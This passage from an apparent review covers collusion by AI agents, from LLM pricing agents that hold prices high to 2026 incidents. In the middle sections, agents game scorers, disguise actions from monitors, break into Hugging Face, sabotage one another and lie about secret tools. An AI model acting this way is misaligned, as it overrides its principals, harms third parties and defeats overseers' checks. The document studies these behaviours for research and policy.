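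Bichler and colleagues changed the price-by-price agents one feature at a time in the differentiated market to find out which feature mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the increase above the competitive price, and so did replacing the detailed history with a summary. When they made all the changes together, only 13% of the increase remained. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are rough.

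Hiding data does not always protect buyers. In another test, an agent that priced round by round faced one that worked from summaries but updated every round. When both saw their rival's prices, the first agent stayed at the price ceiling and the second occasionally charged one step less. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Prices then moved in cycles and averaged 0.26, down from 0.36 when both agents saw each other's prices but still far above the cost of 0.10.

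In these mixed markets, each tested in a single run, the agents also divided the gains unevenly. In the first case, the agent that stayed at the ceiling got 34% of the joint profit, or about 87 per round, compared with at most 13 under competition. The split was far more uneven in a similar pair based on GPT-5.6 Terra, where one agent took 96% of the profit while prices stayed near the ceiling. The other earned about 9 per round, no more than it could have earned under competition, although it could have won every buyer by pricing slightly below its rival. An employer might suspect a bribe if a human employee did this, but there is no sign that the agent meant to help its rival, and one run cannot show whether it was making a systematic mistake.

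Firms have a reason to adopt these agents even if the agents don't raise prices. Over 2,000 rounds, the version that updated every 25 rounds earned 71% to 72% of the joint profit against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. But a price-by-price agent lost to a learner that used its rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. The learner earned 71% of the joint profit, again in a single run. It stayed slightly below the language model's high prices until the model stopped charging them.

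### Dividing up products

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing products between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with two firms that could each produce two goods. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The agents did not know that the experiment would last 50 rounds.

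If the firms compete for a single round, each produces about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper good and acts as a monopolist, it produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Either firm could then gain 200 in a round by making the other good as well. The threat of renewed competition is enough to deter this if δ is at least 0.36.

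In an illustrative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely, and neither returned to one it had left. Buyers kept about 73% of the benefit they would have received under competition, compared with the 67% they would have kept under complete monopoly.

Some specialisation is efficient when firms have different costs, so specialisation alone isn't evidence of collusion. Lin and colleagues tested six models, always paired with copies of themselves. Many divided the goods, but only a few also restricted production enough to harm buyers. In another run, GPT-4.1 still produced a collusive division when the costs were 49 and 50, and efficiency is a much weaker explanation when costs are that close.

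*Institutional AI* (2026) later used this experiment as the starting point for its own tests of firms that choose quantities.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Most of these experiments prevent the agents from communicating, which makes collusion as difficult as possible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game run with and without a private channel between the agents. Three to eight agents sold a product with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had the channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

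Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competing sellers of the same product with the same costs would also end up charging the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the matched price was above the competitive level, which Anthropic does not report. The agreed minimum prices are stronger evidence of collusion because the agents stated what they were doing.

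Similar agents do not always cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies that reason alike may quickly settle on a collusive price but may also abandon it together.

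The agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation could communicate by means other than their prices, and Claude Opus 4.6 used this ability to propose common price levels. Fish and colleagues infer from that test that pricing agents in real markets might collude more than those in their own experiment. Unlike matched prices, messages would at least leave a record of an agreement.

### From simulated markets to real ones

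In nearly all of these markets, buyers follow a fixed formula. Sellers have no stock to clear, no new competitors appear, and customers don't become loyal or learn to wait for discounts. Real buyers may also use agents that have weaknesses. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers, without any agreement, independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harmed consumers.

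The runs are short compared with the life of a business. Lee's 200 rounds would last about two days if prices changed every 15 minutes. That is long enough to show that high prices can appear quickly, but not whether they would survive a change in costs, a new competitor or a software update. In Lee's pilot, runs that settled did so within 200 rounds and then stayed much the same until round 300, so a somewhat longer run in an unchanging market would probably add little.

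Small details of the prompt may also influence the price. Lee's agents could charge from 0 to 5 and were given a unit cost of 1. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is the middle of the permitted range, and Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the upper limit. If the models chose their opening prices this way, a different upper limit, which Lee did not test, could have changed those prices and perhaps the final ones.

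Most of the models tested were small or cheap. Much stronger ones are now available, and the existing results show no steady trend that would predict how these would behave. GPT-4 reached almost the full monopoly profit with one prompt, while the newer GPT-5.2 captured less than half of the extra profit with the same prompt. In a slightly different set-up, GPT-5-mini priced above the monopoly level. Lee's rankings of the four companies' models are likely to become outdated as the companies release new models.

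Language models' training data also probably includes economics textbooks, court cases and research on algorithmic collusion, so an agent might imitate their accounts of how sellers avoid price wars. Lin and colleagues chose their two-product market partly because published texts rarely discuss it. Fish and colleagues made it harder to recall the right price by hiding the demand formula and multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10. Neither precaution prevents a model from recalling the general idea that undercutting starts price wars.

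For buyers, it makes little difference whether an agent worked out this idea or remembered it. The distinction matters more for predicting what agents will do outside markets. An agent that repeats what it has read about price wars might behave differently when it reviews another agent's code, while one that can work out how to cooperate in an unfamiliar situation might do so there too. Fish and colleagues add that publishing more research and court cases about colluding algorithms could make the problem worse, because future models will learn from them.

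## Experiments and incidents with agents working for one organisation

Colluding pricing agents mostly harm customers, but when several agents share one organisation's work, they harm the organisation itself if some of them prioritise another goal over that work. Researchers have studied this in simulated workplaces. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also coordinated in ways that the organisations testing them had not approved.

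### A joint task with a known best solution

*Colosseum* places language-model agents in three simulated workplaces, where they divide up software tickets, schedule meetings, or manage patients and supplies in hospitals. The agents discuss their plans in a common channel, and then each makes its own choices. Every combination of choices has a score, which is the sum of the individual agents' rewards, so the researchers can work out the best plan and measure how far the agents fell short of it.

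This shortfall is the overall regret. To see who benefited, the researchers also calculate each agent's own regret, the extra reward it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose four agents divide up a company's software tickets, and the best plan would earn each of them 10 points. Agents A and B privately agree on the tickets they want, then falsely tell C and D that some other good tickets are taken.

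| Agent | Reward | Best reward it could get by switching alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The agents earn 30 points instead of 40, so the overall regret is 10. The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 3 outside it, which gives a coalition advantage of 2.5.

The advantage doesn't reveal a motive, because it could be just as large if A and B had used their channel only to avoid choosing the same ticket, while C and D chose the same one. It can also miss harm. If A and B took all the good tickets, C and D would have no regret, because they would have nothing better to switch to. The researchers therefore also have a language model rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

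### What a private channel changes

In the main experiment, two agents in each group got a private channel but were still told to serve the common task. The researchers ran this test with 19 models and compared each with a control group in which all agents used the public channel. They then repeated the test and also told the pair to maximise its own combined reward.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
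|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even if nobody asks them to. The count of 11 models is weak evidence for this, because it includes any rise in the advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about one time in three. Fifteen or more would show a rise only about one time in a hundred, so the evidence that the instruction matters is much stronger.

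The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. They quote one private message, from a pair without the instruction, that could have come from a good colleague. In it, an agent claims a high-priority job that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another so that they don't duplicate work.

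### Collusion on paper

The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Across the 19 models, the change in coalition advantage had a weak negative correlation with the change in the collusion rating, both with and without the instruction. Some pairs planned to collude but made choices that did not benefit them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In an earlier version of the study, this happened with two Kimi K2 models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, the pair gained an advantage that the model reading the messages did not predict.

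Agents that plan to collude but don't benefit from it ("collusion on paper") haven't necessarily abandoned the plan. They may coordinate badly, or they may have no choices that would help them. The second possibility appears in the hospital experiments, where one agent controls supplies that all departments need. When the researchers told a coalition to benefit itself without lowering overall performance, it generally succeeded if it included this agent, with an average regret of at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions made up only of departments had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32 because they controlled too little.

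Coalitions did best when they presented poor choices to other agents as helpful advice. Claiming authority or offering to trade favours sometimes backfired because both colluders went after the same task, which raised the coalition's regret to more than two and a half times its usual level. For a company, these results from agents told to collude suggest that an agent's control over shared resources matters at least as much as its willingness to join a coalition.

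### Accepting a secret advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether agents choose to have a private channel, which *Colosseum* gives them automatically. The agents compete with each other, so the victims of collusion are rival players, not a shared principal. Four agents play either a bluffing card game or a game in which they gather apples and must keep a river clean for more apples to grow.

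The researchers offer one agent a tool, either a private channel to a partner or strategic hints that only the pair can see. In the standard offer, they tell the agent that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. The tool works only if the chosen partner also accepts, and there is no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but both often accepted when the offer didn't mention the unfairness and said only that access was private and exclusive. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same sensitivity to wording in four newer models.

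| Model | Accepts "unfair" channel | Accepts neutrally described channel | Accepts "unfair" hints | Accepts neutrally described hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

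A company that tests its agents with an openly unfair offer could therefore conclude too quickly that they will refuse to collude, because anyone who wanted them to collude would have no reason to mention the unfairness.

Acceptance isn't clear evidence of disloyalty. The standard offer came from the game's designer, so an agent could regard the tool as part of the game. When the researchers removed this attribution, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, although most of the models that had accepted it still did nearly every time. The agents also had instructions to maximise their points. Without these instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel.

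Four small models then played with the tools. In the card game, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without a tool. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The hints had similar effects but are weaker evidence of collusion, because they included an instruction to the partners not to challenge each other.

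Zeng and Rudzicz then asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. If an observer could check the record, the agents almost always told the truth. If the observer could see only their public statement, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting one, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 often also denied accepting a fair tool that was open to everyone, so it wasn't only hiding collusion. The agents were playing a bluffing game and may have treated the false statement as another bluff. Even so, an organisation would be unwise to rely on an agent's report of its dealings with other agents.

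### What similar agents do in the same situation

In several of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, copies of one model worked on a shared project. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate version of the code to work on, and 18 gave theirs the same name. They had not agreed on the name, but they ran on the same model and had the same instructions.

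Making the same choice is harmless when agents pick names but causes problems when they compete for a limited resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with little capacity. They resorted to sending requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma failed jointly in a similar way when they betrayed each other at the same time.

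Agents can also agree on a bad decision without meaning to harm their principal. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. So if four agents recommend the wrong candidate, they may have relied on the facts they shared rather than colluded.

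Copies of one model can come into conflict. Anthropic gave three of them the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and tried to lock each other out of the system. Anthropic repeated this experiment with several models, in 120 four-hour runs each. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though it sometimes locked the other agents out first. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not end at all.

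In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they settled the matter themselves with a contest over which version of the program ran best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks.

If the three instructions had come from three departments of a company, two departments' agents would have dropped their assigned work under a deal nobody had approved. The company as a whole might still have been glad the conflict was over.

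### The OpenAI agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, and intended the agents to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. In the first known message, from a training run in May, an agent asked others for a missing file. OpenAI's security team deleted the messages in early July while repairing the service, without understanding their significance. Within days, the agents set up a new message board.

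Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. In their largest joint projects, the agents tried to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 of them also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

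OpenAI had not approved the communication or the break-in, so the coordination went against the wishes of the agents' own principal. It also harmed another company. The agents had a common interest in coordinating because a general way to fool the scorer would help all of them. Most already had the answer that the scorer would accept, but they kept going because they believed it would also check how they had obtained the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

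Some agents volunteered for experiments that could leave them unable to finish their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Under the payoff-based definition of collusion from Foxabbott and colleagues, such a volunteer might count as a victim. But volunteers often had little to lose, because many agents had impossible tasks and some believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent looking for volunteers argued that they had little to lose and that the experiment could save hundreds of others.

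Agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. One recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but went ahead after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. But copies of the same model did not all behave alike. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

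At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contain actions that an agent had disguised to hide how it had obtained its answers. In every known case, the agent disguised them as a small test. METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and saw no sign that they were thinking of human readers. The scorer had no part in the deception, unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, who hides evidence in return for a favour.

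METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its figures for their communication. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR states that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

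### Mythos 5 in British security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten used Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall, and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

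Coordination was only part of what happened. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used. AISI had set up the runs to test the agents independently. If an agent builds on an earlier agent's work, AISI can't tell what it can do alone, so the test is less useful to AISI even if nobody else is harmed.

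In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A single agent did most of this, and the people it invented were not other agents colluding with it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of isolation to leave each other messages. It had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

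### Why the agents may have cooperated

Both organisations ran their tests with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers would encounter. AISI had switched off filters that block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards, and the monitors it uses on many other runs were not active. In a later test on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. They are more relevant to AI companies' internal work, where safeguards may be weaker.

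Many of the OpenAI agents were also cheating before they met. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to METR, agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on impossible tasks. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that already trying to cheat may have made the agents more receptive to each other's influence, because the group's behaviour justified what they were doing. Anderson therefore leaves open how strongly bad behaviour spread between them. The board clearly made the agents more capable, since they could use each other's discoveries, but that doesn't show it would have made agents with solvable tasks behave badly.

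In several runs of the British tests, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI also saw unapproved behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so seemingly impossible tasks don't explain all of it.

The agents' similarity is another likely factor. About 95% of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies that face the same obstacle can find the same shortcut independently, just as 18 of Anthropic's agents chose the same name. This could explain why so many agents started to cheat, but not why they assigned each other work, answered requests and waited for each other's signals, which required communication.

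OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication may have grown out of its training, which teaches some models to delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. An agent that has learned to accept assignments from a coordinating agent may also accept them from a stranger on a message board. Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than the alternative, that agents had learned from other training that working together is a good way to obtain rewards. Developers could correct the first problem by teaching agents whose instructions to follow, which OpenAI is now trying to do. The second could reappear wherever agents would score better by working together than by doing what their principal intended.

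## Evidence from markets that already use pricing software

Petrol stations, online shops, landlords and electricity suppliers were using pricing software before language-model agents became common. Their records can show whether real customers paid more. But researchers usually can't inspect the software, so they have to infer from prices and sales whether it competes or coordinates.

### Why a price rise is hard to interpret

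Suppose a petrol station installs pricing software in May and earns a 10% higher margin by autumn. The margin could have risen for reasons other than weaker competition. The owner may have bought the software because a new housing estate was about to bring in more drivers. Wholesale fuel may have become cheaper, which would have raised margins at stations without the software too. Or the station may have charged too little before, and the software corrected the mistake.

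The last possibility, that the software helps each user follow the market more closely, is the hardest to rule out. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) call this responsive pricing and work out how its effects on rents and occupancy would differ from those of software that coordinates its users.

| Comparison | Software only prices more responsively | Software coordinates its users |
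|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users charge more | Users charge more |
| Users and non-users in a downturn | Users charge less | Users charge more |
| Users in areas where more rivals have the software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

A boom therefore cannot separate the two explanations. A downturn can reveal responsive pricing, but software may do both things at once.

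### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changes its prices. They treated a station as an adopter if several measures of its pricing changed within about four weeks of each other. Roughly 30% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

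Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used decisions at brand headquarters as an instrument. When a brand adopts the software nationally, its station in a particular town becomes more likely to use it for reasons that have little to do with that town. Comparing stations on this basis removes much of the bias that arises when local owners adopt the software because they expect good business.

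In the 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely improved each station's pricing, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too. The most informative comparison is between areas with just two stations, where the average margin rose by 28% when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did, according to the 2020 working paper. The margin is only a small part of the pump price. A 28% rise in a margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would add about 2 cents to the price of a litre.

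In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, conclude cautiously that the software may have softened competition. A structural break could also come from a new manager or pricing policy, and a headquarters that buys software may change other things at the same time. The breaks also don't identify the supplier, so the comparison of duopolies can't show whether both stations bought from the same company. If they did, its software could have coordinated them directly, a possibility that Clark and Ershov raise. If they bought from different companies, the result would be much closer to the simulations, in which separate programs learn to keep prices high.

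### Online shops that reprice automatically

Many online sellers use a simpler tool called a repricer, which changes a seller's price according to a fixed rule when rivals change theirs. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, tracked prices before and after sellers started using one. The sellers cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

Repricing companies responded to such price wars with "resetting" strategies, in which the repricer regularly raises its price to prompt rivals to do the same. If they do, the undercutting starts again from a higher level. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a strategy. A price of 100 that fell by 10% and then rose by 11.4% would end at about 100, so resetting could cancel the whole benefit to buyers.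 However, the two estimates come from different groups of products, and few products in the data had cycling prices. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle equals the monopoly price, so prices could rise considerably if more sellers adopt resetting.

The Sling quotes repricing companies advertising that they "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7", but it finds no obvious sharing of confidential data between sellers.

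A repricer can raise prices even without resets. Suppose one seller in the two-seller logit market sets its price once a week, while its rival's software always charges 0.05 less. The slower seller gains little by cutting its price, because the software follows it down. Its most profitable price is about 1.94, and the software then charges 1.89. A rule that always undercuts the rival therefore brings both sellers close to the monopoly price of 1.93, without any learning or threats. Calder-Wang and Kim cite *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* by Brown and MacKay (2023) as further evidence that repricers can raise prices.

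Algorithms that control advertising as well as price do not always raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) combined simulations with Amazon data and found that learning algorithms can settle below competitive prices when searching takes shoppers a lot of effort, because the sellers also learn to spend less on advertising.

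### American rents

Calder-Wang and Kim studied software that recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. Two products dominated the market: YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. The researchers searched archived websites, press releases and social media to learn which management companies used which product and when. They combined these findings with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings, about a quarter of which used the software.

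Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations, so it matters whose profit the software maximises. Suppose a building would lose ten tenants if it raised rents, and four of them would move to other buildings that use the same software. Software that serves only this landlord should count all ten as lost. If it maximised the joint profit of all its users, it would count six and recommend a higher rent. RealPage has not published enough about its calculations to show which of these its software does.

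The data support responsive pricing. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users of the software charged lower rents than comparable non-users and filled more of their flats. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty flats. But the data also showed signs of coordination, because users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product. The number of buildings that used the competing product had no significant effect. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim then tested the software's behaviour more directly.

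Their method is a conduct test, which compares how well different assumptions about a firm's aims explain its choices. They first estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then used these estimates to calculate how far above cost rents would be if each landlord maximised its own profit, and if the software maximised the combined profit of all its users. For a flat that rents for $1,500, the first assumption might imply a markup of $400 and a cost of $1,100, and the second a markup of $425 and a cost of $1,075. Some factors affect competition but not costs, so the costs implied by the correct assumption should be unrelated to those factors.

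For the period before RealPage bought LRO, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of each product but showed no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. The average difference in markup was $25 per flat per month in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim apply this to 4.2 million flats and estimate a national total of about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying the two figures gives about $1.3 billion.

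The takeover of LRO could have provided a cleaner test, since it left RealPage supplying over 95% of the software's users. Rents did not change significantly in the following year, even where the takeover combined two large groups. This could mean that the software did not coordinate rents, or that RealPage kept the products separate, as the company maintains.

The conduct test does not show how landlords might have come to coordinate, and other researchers have proposed explanations that don't involve coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that when competitors pool their data, prices can change even if each still maximises its own profit. PYMNTS describes work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol on landlords who keep a flat empty because a better-paying tenant may turn up later. Higher rents and more empty flats are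 therefore weaker evidence of coordination than they seem. The same work suggests why the estimate is only $25. When most buildings are nearly full, a tenant who leaves one has few others to move to, so landlords gain little by coordinating.

### Australian grid batteries

Electricity markets allow a more direct test, because researchers can see every bid and calculate what would have happened if a bid had been different. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) uses this approach to study large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. The batteries charge when power is cheap, usually around midday, and sell it in the evening when solar output fades.

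The market operator holds an auction every five minutes in each region. It accepts the cheapest offers until they meet demand, and every accepted seller receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. A battery's owner divides its capacity among up to ten price bands. The owner must fix the bands' prices the day before, but can move capacity between bands until shortly before the auction. Capacity priced above the final price stays unsold.

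Few people could do this by hand every five minutes, so owners leave it to software called an autobidder. The owner sets goals and limits, such as how much risk to take, and the software writes the bids. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override its bids. According to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, every large battery in the market uses some form of bidding platform.

Eschenbaum used company filings, public statements and known combinations of hardware and software to link 42 of 52 batteries to a software provider. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of them and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10, and together these batteries made up about two thirds of the capacity with a known provider. Some of the links are only probable, particularly where Eschenbaum inferred Tesla's software from Tesla's hardware.

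Batteries with the same provider tended to change their bids at similar times. After July 2025, when the market operator began publishing more data on how much energy batteries had stored, the average correlation in the timing of bid changes was 0.35 for two batteries in the same region with the same provider, but only 0.04 for two batteries with different providers. Two batteries that use the same forecast will both raise their bids when it predicts a shortage, even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately, so this correlation is not evidence of collusion.

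### How the battery test works

The five-step conduct test instead checks whether batteries passed up profit they should have taken, and who benefited when they did.

1. **Value the stored energy.** A battery that sells now has less to sell later. Eschenbaum estimates what each unit of energy is worth if the battery keeps it, working backwards from the end of the trading day. In the late afternoon and evening, a megawatt-hour (MWh) in a moderately charged battery was typically worth about $130. (All amounts for this market are in Australian dollars.)
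2. **Change one bid.** He takes capacity that a battery had priced just above the market price and moves some of it down, so that the battery would sell more. All other bids stay the same.
3. **Run the auction again.** A copy of the market operator's calculation finds the new price and who would have sold what. When given the original bids, it reproduces the actual price with a median error of 5 cents per MWh.
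4. **Compare profits.** He calculates the change in profit for the battery's owner and for other owners whose batteries use the same provider.
5. **Find the weight that best explains the bids.** The conduct parameter, λ, is the weight that a battery's bids appear to place on those other owners' profits. At 0, the software considers only its own client. At 1, it treats a dollar for another client as equal to a dollar for its own.

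Suppose the price is $150 per MWh and a battery's stored energy is worth $130 per MWh. The battery is selling 3 MWh in this auction and could sell 2 more, which would lower the price to $148. Its owner would earn $36 on the extra sales and lose $6 on the original 3 MWh, for a gain of $30. Other owners whose batteries use the same provider are selling 20 MWh in total and would lose $40.

If the battery doesn't make the extra sales, a λ of 0 leaves a missed gain of $30 unexplained. A λ of 0.5 leaves $30 − 0.5 × $40, or $10, unexplained, and a λ of 0.75 or more leaves nothing. Eschenbaum squares the unexplained gains, adds them up over many such changes and chooses the λ between 0 and 1 that makes the total smallest. He tested about 46,700 changes to evening electricity bids from 12 Tesla-run and 7 Fluence-run batteries.

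### What the test found

The table shows the results by the provider's share of near-margin capacity, the battery capacity offered at prices close to the market price. "Explained" is how much the squared unexplained gains fall when the estimated λ replaces a λ of 0.

| Provider's share | Tesla: λ | Tesla: explained | Fluence: λ | Fluence: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
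| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

Eschenbaum concludes that the software takes rival owners' profits into account almost fully when the provider's share is between about 30% and 70%. Below 30%, the estimate of λ is still 1, but it explains almost nothing, so he finds no effect there. Above 70%, too few cases involve more than one owner to draw a conclusion. Shares between 30% and 70% are common. Tesla's share was in that range in 98% of evening auctions in Queensland.

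A λ of 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. A lower price hurts nearly every seller, so counting rivals' losses almost always makes a missed gain look smaller, which tends to push the estimate towards 1. When Eschenbaum randomly reassigned the rivals' losses among the Tesla cases, λ usually still came out at 1. The explained share is better evidence because it was rarely above about 5% after reassignment, compared with 14% to 28% in the real Tesla data. Even so, at least 72% of the squared missed gains remain unexplained in every row of the table. The data show that the software's bids fit better if it gives weight to its other clients, but they don't show that it maximises their joint profit exactly.

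The software may behave the same way above and below the 30% threshold. A provider with little capacity near the market price has few other clients to protect, so even software with a λ of 1 would hold back less. Eschenbaum argues that his sample below 30% was large enough to reveal an effect of the size he found above it, and that the sharp increase suggests the threshold is real.

### Other explanations for the missed profit

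For both providers, the real group of batteries explained the bids better than any of 500 placebo groups. Eschenbaum assembled the placebo groups from batteries with different providers and owners, and matched each to the real group in number and capacity. The comparison tests whether the provider matters, since any group of batteries that is selling power loses money when the price falls.

| | Real group | Average placebo group |
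|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 19.6% | 13.2% |
| Fluence | 9.7% | 2.1% |

For Tesla, the average placebo group achieves about two thirds of the real group's improvement, so only about a third is specific to the provider. That third is too large to be chance, but part of it could have an innocent explanation. Batteries with the same provider tend to bid alike for innocent reasons, and the placebo groups don't match the real ones in how similarly their batteries bid.

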